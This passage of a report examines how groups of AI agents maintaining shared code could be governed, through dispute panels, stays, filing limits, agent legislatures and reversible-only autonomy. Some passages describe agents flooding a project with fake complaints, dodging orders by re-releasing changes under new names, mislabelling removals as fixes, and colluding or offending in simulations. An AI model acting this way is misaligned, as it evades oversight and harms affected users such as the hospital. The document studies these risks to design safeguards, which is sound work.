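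Shared code has at least three places where someone could carry out a ruling in a similar way.

| Who | What they could do | What they couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| The repository host, such as GitHub | Restore deleted code, freeze merging or suspend an account | Change software that people have already installed |
| The package registry | Keep an old version available or block a new one | Reach people who get the software elsewhere |
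| The holders of the signing keys | Sign a restored version so that computers accept it | Make anyone install it |

The last two matter most for the hospital. Its server probably gets the library through a Linux distribution or its supplier, which would also have to offer the restored version.

A registry can act quickly, but its decision in one dispute can cause a much larger problem. In March 2016 the JavaScript registry npm gave the package name "kik" to a messaging company of that name, although the programmer Azer Koçulu was already using it. npm both decided the dispute and enforced its decision. Koçulu withdrew all his packages in protest, including an 11-line program called left-pad. Thousands of other programs depended on left-pad, often indirectly, and developers could no longer build them. npm restored it within about three hours.

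Hosts make mistakes too. In October 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a record industry group claimed it bypassed copy protection. GitHub restored it 24 days later, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation disputed the claim. WordPress.org's takeover of WP Engine's plugin was worse, because the person who controlled the registry was a party to the dispute.

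It would be safer for one body to decide disputes and another to enforce the decisions. A host or registry could agree in advance to carry out a short list of orders from an outside panel, such as keeping a version available, and to publish each order. The host or registry couldn't start a case or choose the remedy. An attacker could still forge an order, and a government could still demand one. Requiring signatures from two of the three panellists would make forgery harder, but it wouldn't stop a court with power over the registry from compelling it to act.

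### A route for the hospital

The following procedure is an untried proposal. It would have to be in place before the agents got the right to merge. The five operators, the registry and the key holders would sign a contract to obey a panel's orders.

Anyone could complain if they could show that a change had damaged something they relied on, even if they had never taken part in the project. The time limit for complaining would start on the day they noticed the harm. An agent could draft the complaint, but a named person would have to confirm it.

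| Time after the pumps disconnect | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The hospital complains, and a duty officer phones it back on its published number |
| 2 hours | The officer orders a stay, and the registry offers the old version again |
| 3 days | The operators reply, and a public draw selects three panellists |
| 10 days | The panel publishes its decision and reasons |
| 20 days | The order takes full effect unless someone has gone to court |

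The stay would leave the new version in place for everyone else. Only those who asked for the old version would get it, after a warning about its weaknesses. Let p be the chance that the complaint is justified, H the harm that the stay would prevent and C the cost of the stay. The officer should grant it if:

p × H > C

A narrow stay lets the officer act on very little evidence. If H is €20,000 and offering the old version to one hospital costs €1,000, the stay is worthwhile as long as the complaint has more than a 5% chance of being justified. If the stay also withdrew the new version from everyone, at a cost of €2 million, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the officer were certain the complaint was justified.

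No panellist would work for any of the five operators or the companies that developed their models. At least one should know the affected field, in this case hospitals. Agents could organise the evidence, but they shouldn't vote, because they might miss the same problems as the agents that approved the change. The operators would pay into the panel's budget at the start of each year, so that a ruling against them couldn't reduce it.

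The panel's written decision would address each kind of dispute separately. The panel might well find that removing the old protocol was technically right and that the agents had followed the project's rules, since no rule required them to look for people who still needed it. On harm, it could find for the hospital, ordering the project to maintain a separate version for a year and the operators to pay for a small server to connect the pumps. If the agents had broken a rule, for example by skipping a notice period, the panel could reverse the whole change and make the agents start again.

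Most disputes wouldn't need this procedure. When maintainers reject an agent's pull request, the agent's operator may be annoyed, but users are no worse off. The operator could ask another maintainer to review the technical argument, without a stay or a panel.

### Thousands of complaints, releases within minutes

Suppose a competitor's agents file 3,000 complaints about the library in one night. At 15 minutes each, the duty officer would need 750 hours, or almost 19 weeks of full-time work, to review them all, and the hospital's complaint could be anywhere in the queue.

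Grouping the complaints would help most. If all 3,000 ask for the old version back, the officer needs to decide only once whether to offer it. The panel would also hear one case per change, however many people complained. An agent could do the sorting, but it might put the hospital's complaint in the wrong group. Complaints that mention a danger to health could go straight to the officer, but the competitor's agents would soon learn to mention one, so the officer phones back on a number from a public directory. An agent can invent a hospital and answer its phone, but it would have trouble getting the number into a health ministry's list. Individuals aren't in such lists, so a patient with a pump at home would need a doctor or pharmacist to vouch for them.

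Fast releases can also make a removal hard to reverse. If the agents release 20 changes a day, they will have released 200 by the time the panel decides, and some of those will depend on the removal. Restoring the old code could then break the new code. The project could avoid this by first turning a feature off with a switch and deleting its code only months later, so that the panel could restore the feature by changing one setting.

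The agents could also obey an order and then, minutes later, make the same change in the next release under another name. An order should therefore specify the required effect, such as "servers that ask for it can still use the old protocol", instead of a version number. The registry could test each new release for that effect and hold back any that failed. This gives the registry some judgment after all, but only over a yes-or-no question.

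### Filing limits, fees and delays

The IETF is already discussing how to limit appeals. The IESG listed only five between the IETF's March and July 2026 meetings, but even a few take up a lot of volunteers' time. In *Requiring Support for Appealing to the IESG and IAB*, Eggert (2026) proposes that three active participants must support an appeal before either body has to consider it. Supporters would only be agreeing that the appeal deserved a hearing. They would have to qualify for the Nominating Committee and could not support the same person twice within a year. A further appeal to the IAB would need new supporters. Eggert credits the idea to a proposal from nineteen years earlier, so concern about abuse of appeals long predates AI agents.

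The rule would slow down one persistent person but might not slow down agents. Eggert's draft limits how often a supporter can back the same appellant, but lets supporters back other appellants too. Three qualified accounts could therefore support 1,000 appeals to the IESG if each were filed under a different name. Limiting the total number of appeals each supporter can back would close this gap. A hospital technician, however, probably doesn't know three people who qualify. The draft lets the IESG and IAB hear an appeal without enough supporters, which could help the technician, but only if someone reads the appeal.

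Fees are harder for agents to get around. At WIPO's price of $1,500, those 3,000 complaints would cost $4.5 million. A hospital could probably pay $1,500, but many volunteers and patients could not, and a rich competitor might think it a low price for delaying a rival's product with a single complaint. A fairer option would be a €50 deposit, which the project would return unless the panel found the complaint abusive. To file 3,000 complaints, the competitor would have to deposit €150,000 and could lose most of it. People who couldn't afford the deposit could have one complaint open at a time without paying, once the officer had verified their identity.

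Automatic delays can protect outsiders, but they are dangerous if complaints trigger them. If each complaint delayed releases by a day, 365 fake accounts could block all releases for a year, including security fixes. A fixed waiting period for every removal of a feature, say 90 days, would not let complainants do this. Urgent fixes would need an exemption, which the agents could exploit by describing a removal as a fix. In the library case that description would be partly true, because the old protocol was weak. The exemption should apply only if a person certifies that attackers are using the weakness now.

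A waiting period helps only people who know about it, and nobody at the hospital reads the library's announcements. But the hospital's server runs the library, so for those 90 days the library could log a warning there whenever a pump connected with the old protocol. The supplier could set the server to forward the warning to the hospital's technicians, who would then have about three months to test a replacement before the pumps disconnected.

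## What institutions have been designed for agent collectives, and what supports them?

Several researchers have designed complete institutions for groups of agents, with their own legislatures and courts, rather than adding a complaints panel or a waiting period to a project that people still run. The most ambitious designs have not been implemented, and the experiments so far involve small groups in simple simulations. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no full society of agents exists yet. They say it would need a large population of agents that have their own objectives, share rules, are free to decide how to act, and keep interacting.

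### Agents as lawmakers

Anbang Ruan of the NetX Foundation wrote three of the most detailed designs, one of them with Xing Zhang. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) criticizes systems in which the same agents plan the work, do it and judge the result. It calls this a "Logic Monopoly" and proposes dividing the three jobs among separate branches. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) develops the idea into a specific system for agents with different owners. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) derives a list of institutions from the sociology of Talcott Parsons.

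AgentCity and the Logic Monopoly proposal both rely on smart contracts. These are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that uses smart contracts to hold its money and count its votes.

| | AgentCity | Logic Monopoly proposal | Parsonian design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Agents, for particular tasks | A legislative branch, for each mission | A legislature, under a constitution |
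| Who carries them out | Software | Agents inside secured hardware | An executive that monitors compliance and handles incidents |
| Who judges | A panel of people | A checking branch, then a "Judicial DAO" | Courts that hear appeals, possibly with human panels |
| Where people stand | They write the constitution and answer for their agents | They govern the society that agents join | Their values limit every other institution |
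| Evidence | A five-agent pilot | A worked example on paper | A checklist applied to one existing system |

Suppose the encryption library used AgentCity. An agent proposing to drop the old protocol would need five sponsors. The agents would discuss the evidence, then rank the options. Each agent would have one vote, and at least 60% would have to take part. The winner would be the option that beat the most others in head-to-head comparisons. Software would check the decision against the constitution, and another agent would turn it into a smart contract. Agents would then bid for the work, and a formula would choose among them, weighting quality at 60% and price at 40%.

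The constitutional check covers the budget, the skills required, the separation of the branches and whether the steps fit together, so it would not reveal the hospital's pumps.

People keep considerable power. Every agent has a human owner, who puts down a deposit. A panel of at least five people can freeze agents, seize deposits and amend the constitution. Agents can't change the constitution or the voting procedure, so they would have only part of the authority that level 4 describes.

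One vote per agent favours owners who can afford many deposits. Ruan and Zhang propose detecting voting blocs by flagging agents whose rankings of the options are suspiciously similar. They plan to test this with five agents that submit identical rankings, and acknowledge that such a bloc is the easiest kind to detect.

They also calculate that bribing a majority of the panel would cost 67–80% of a task's value, and call such bribery irrational. But it is irrational only if the briber would gain less than the bribe costs. An attacker could use a €10,000 task to put a backdoor into an encryption library, and the backdoor might be worth millions to them.

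AgentCity has no main results yet. Ruan and Zhang planned 40 runs with 200 agents each, but had completed only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts. In September, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) still listed AgentCity as having reported no completed evaluation. The planned runs will also use a simulation with fixed decision rules in place of the human panel, so even good results wouldn't show that real people could judge cases quickly enough.

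The Logic Monopoly proposal adds a useful requirement that its checking branch approve work before anyone releases a result or does something irreversible. Ruan illustrates this with a financial settlement across several countries, but the case is a design exercise. The system would also use a token called $NETX, so Ruan's foundation has an interest in it. Ruan concedes that more theory is needed on legitimacy, meaning when everyone should accept the decisions of such a DAO.

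Parsons, a twentieth-century American sociologist, held that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into four, which gives 16 institutions, and divides those into 64 yes-or-no items. The ecosystem around OpenClaw, the open source agent project, had about 19% of the 64 items, or 17% to 30% under other assumptions. Ruan found no coordination between the institutions that existed.

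That score measures how closely OpenClaw matches Parsons's theory, not whether adding the missing institutions would make the ecosystem safer. Ruan presents the framework as a way to organise ideas, not as a testable claim. The framework could still be a useful checklist. In the library case, it would have shown that the project had quality control but no body to hear appeals.

### What agents' protocols leave out

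The protocols that agents use today support very little of this. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) checked five protocols for six features that they think a self-governing group needs. Besides MCP, the five include A2A, Google's protocol for agents to find one another and delegate tasks, and ACP, IBM's format for structured messages between agents. A protocol got two points for each feature it fully supported, one for partial support and none if its specification lacked the feature.

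| Feature | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: admitting and removing members, assigning roles | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deliberation: making, challenging and answering claims | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Voting: quorums, rounds and counting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dissent: keeping minority views with the decision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human escalation: sending a decision to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit: a record that shows tampering and lets others replay the decision | 1 | 0 | 0 |
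| Total out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

(The other two protocols, ANP and ERC-8004, scored 0 and 2. The scores describe the specifications as of June 2026.)

A group can still govern itself if a protocol lacks a feature, but it would have to build that feature itself, and two groups' versions might not work together. For example, the bank's agent could send an objection over MCP as ordinary text, but the receiving software would have no standard way to recognise it as an objection, check that the sender was a member or keep it with the final decision.

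Low scores are therefore not necessarily a defect. Email has no voting feature either, yet the IETF, which deliberately avoids votes, has used it for decades to reach decisions. The lack of rules for escalating decisions to humans matters more. MCP lets a tool's server ask a user for information, but it doesn't define when a group's decision must go to a person. A2A allows extensions that could add such a rule, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed a governance extension in the six months or more they considered.

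### Project rules that software can enforce

A narrower proposal would make the rules of existing projects precise enough for software to apply. *Towards Automated Governance* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 of the most popular software projects on GitHub. Only six explained who accepts code and how, and only two described their governance fully.

Ait and colleagues designed a small language for writing such rules. People use it to list a project's human and agent members, give each a role and a voting weight, and set how members make decisions. When someone opens a pull request, a program finds the relevant rule, records the votes, and merges or rejects the change at the deadline. Depending on the rule, people, agents or both can judge the change. The researchers built a working prototype and translated some projects' policies into the language, but they have not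 yet studied how it affects projects over time.

In the library case, the maintainers could have required approval from both a majority of the agents and a person before anyone removed a feature. The program enforcing that rule would still have to detect a removal that an agent had labelled as a cleanup. Software will also enforce a poor rule exactly as written. Ait and colleagues' example policy passes a change with only 40% of the votes.

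### Experiments with rules and penalties

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing a group's rules can change its results even when the agents and their payoffs stay the same. But whether anything enforces the rules matters a great deal.

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents ran competing companies and decided how much of each product to make. Agents in this kind of market often divide the products between them instead of competing. The researchers ran 90 simulations without rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and 90 in which software looked for signs of collusion and applied published penalties. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules and 5.6% of those with penalties. The written ban made no reliable difference.

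Penalties failed to stop repeat offences in a more violent setting. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, put ten agents in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal and punch one another. All ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier simulated town of Grok agents had been especially violent. One agent, Anchor, had instructions to create conflict. In the ten runs that let agents report offences from anywhere, Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next offence was one hour of game time. Software that blocked harmful actions before they took effect prevented every offence.

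The two results are consistent, because a fine can influence an agent that is trying to make money, while Anchor's instructions gave it little reason to care about one. The other nine agents in the town did commit fewer offences when the rules promised certain proof (11, compared with 28 when proof depended on witnesses), but the promise itself could have caused the difference.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the town's records. No offences occurred when that organisation was honest. When it cheated, its agents committed 71 offences, and it upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. It also brought 55 false charges against innocent agents, and all 55 led to punishment. The same cheating failed completely when every organisation checked a shared record for itself.

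This is good evidence against letting one of the five operators keep the library's only log, although two of the researchers designed the record system they tested. Under its rules, an action went ahead only if every other organisation accepted it. The experiment didn't include an organisation that rejected valid actions, and such an organisation could have brought the town to a halt. This kind of filter also wouldn't have helped the hospital, because merging an approved change is an ordinary action.

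In Rehm's experiment, groups of five agents shared a fishery, wrote their own laws as short programs and passed them by majority vote. When fish were plentiful, 75% of the 40 groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that couldn't. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, only 2.5% of groups with laws succeeded, and no group without them did.

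Some laws expelled a member to save the rest. In a separate test, agents approved one such law 8% of the time when the ballot named the member who would be expelled, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed nobody being removed. Most voters in the second case described the removal in their own words, so they had noticed it. A proposal to "remove an old protocol version" similarly doesn't name the people who would lose service. Rehm's result suggests adding a list of them, though nobody has tested this on code.

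### Ostrom's principles when members can be copied

AgentCity and the study of protocols both draw on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined how communities manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, and identified eight principles behind the arrangements that last. Several of these principles assume that each member is a single person who will stay in the community over time.

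| Ostrom's principle | What changes if members are agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Fails if one operator can join a thousand times |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Still works if someone reports the conditions |
| A say for most people whom the rules affect | Fails if each copy gets a vote |
| Monitoring by members or people answerable to them | Gets cheaper, but copies may miss the same things |
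| Penalties that grow with repeated offences | Fail if an agent can restart under a new name |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Get harder if agents can file complaints in bulk |
| Outside authorities that accept the group's right to make rules | Little change |
| Small groups within larger ones | Little change |

One of Ostrom's best-known cases is the Swiss Alpine village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule let villagers send only as many cows to the shared pasture as they could feed through the winter. No one could gain by claiming extra cows, since each one needed hay. A copied agent needs very little, so a limit on agents has to count something scarce, such as verified operators. Copying code doesn't use it up the way grazing uses up grass. The resource most at risk is the maintainers' time, which a cap on each operator's open pull requests would protect.

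Exclusion worked in such villages because a family that lost its grazing rights lost part of its living. An agent loses nothing that lasts. The penalty has to fall on the operator instead, for example through a deposit or a ban on all its agents. If an operator could gain G by cheating and the chance of getting caught is p, a deposit D deters cheating only when:

p × D > G

If the gain is €10,000 and the chance of detection is 50%, the deposit would have to exceed €20,000. A bank could easily pay that, but most volunteers could not. It would be better to ask for deposits only from operators whose agents can merge or release code.

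Under Ostrom's third principle, the hospital would also have a say in the project's rules, since they affect it. AgentCity, however, gives votes only to the agents that do the work.

### Rules run by code: two blockchain cases

Blockchain organisations are the closest real-world test of rules that software carries out automatically. Their voters have mostly been people rather than AI agents, but real money has been at stake.

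The best-known case is an investment fund called The DAO, which raised about $150 million in the cryptocurrency ether in spring 2016. Its code paid out a withdrawal before reducing the member's balance. In June, an attacker used this to withdraw the same money repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued that it wasn't theft because the code allowed it.

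The fund's code kept the attacker from moving the money for several weeks. Developers of Ethereum, the blockchain on which the fund ran, used that time to write a new version of its software that would transfer the ether to a refund contract. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87% favoured the change, but voters held only a small share of all ether. In July most of the network switched to the new version. Those who objected kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic, which still exists. The DAO's rules did not provide for the software change, the poll or the split.

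Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, lost its money through a valid vote. People received votes for depositing money, and an emergency procedure let a proposal take effect after one day if it had two thirds of the votes. In April 2022 an attacker proposed handing over the project's funds. A day later, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it, won the vote, collected the funds and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

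The rules included no way to return the money. The developers shut the system down. When it reopened in August, a group of people with shared keys controlled changes to the code.

Someone could do the same with agents by registering a thousand of them just before a vote and deleting them afterwards. As with packed committees, fixing the list of voters before a proposal arrives would stop anyone who registers agents at the last minute, but not someone who registers them well ahead. A delay between the vote and its effect would give people time to step in. These two notorious failures don't show how often such organisations fail, but in both cases people had to act outside the written rules. AgentCity at least writes the power to intervene into its rules in advance.

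### Existing bodies and reversible work

A much simpler option is to keep today's standards bodies, foundations and maintainers, and let agents act alone only when people can undo the result. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Palin, 2026) describes something close to this for AI that repairs routers and similar equipment. It is a March 2026 draft, not an IETF standard.

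In this design, the AI model can only suggest a repair. A separate program checks that the repair is on a fixed list and that the network's operator has allowed it. The system saves the device's current settings, makes the change and measures the device again. If the problem hasn't improved, it restores the old settings and alerts a person. By default, the system can make up to five repairs an hour, and only one irreversible repair a day on the same target. It can't change its own rules, and if it can't reach a person, it stops making repairs and only monitors.

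This works well for a router because the system can measure the device it changed. The library's agents would have measured the library, found it healthy and left the change in place while the hospital's pumps were offline. Restoring deleted code takes minutes, but nobody can restore the nurses' lost hours or undo an injury to a patient. A change should therefore count as reversible only if someone could reverse it before outsiders lost a service. Under that rule, agents could still fix bugs, write tests and prepare migrations, while people would decide on removals, releases, keys and changes to the rules.

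The main drawback is that the existing bodies keep their faults. Companies have packed these bodies' committees, appeals can take more than a year, and none of the bodies gave the hospital a seat. Human review could also become a bottleneck as agents produce more changes. AgentCity tries to solve that problem and might eventually succeed, but it has no main results yet. The IETF and open source foundations have decades of decisions, including known failures, that others can examine.

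A project can also borrow parts of the larger designs without giving agents a legislature. Each operator could keep and check its own copy of the log. The maintainers could write their merging rules in a form that software can enforce, and a human panel could have the power to freeze a release.

The hardest case for this approach is an attack at night, when an agent might have a fix within minutes but every maintainer is asleep. Waiting for a person may be sensible for a router, but for a library on millions of servers, a delay of a few hours could do serious damage. To avoid that delay, the project would need maintainers on call around the clock, and few volunteer projects can pay for that.
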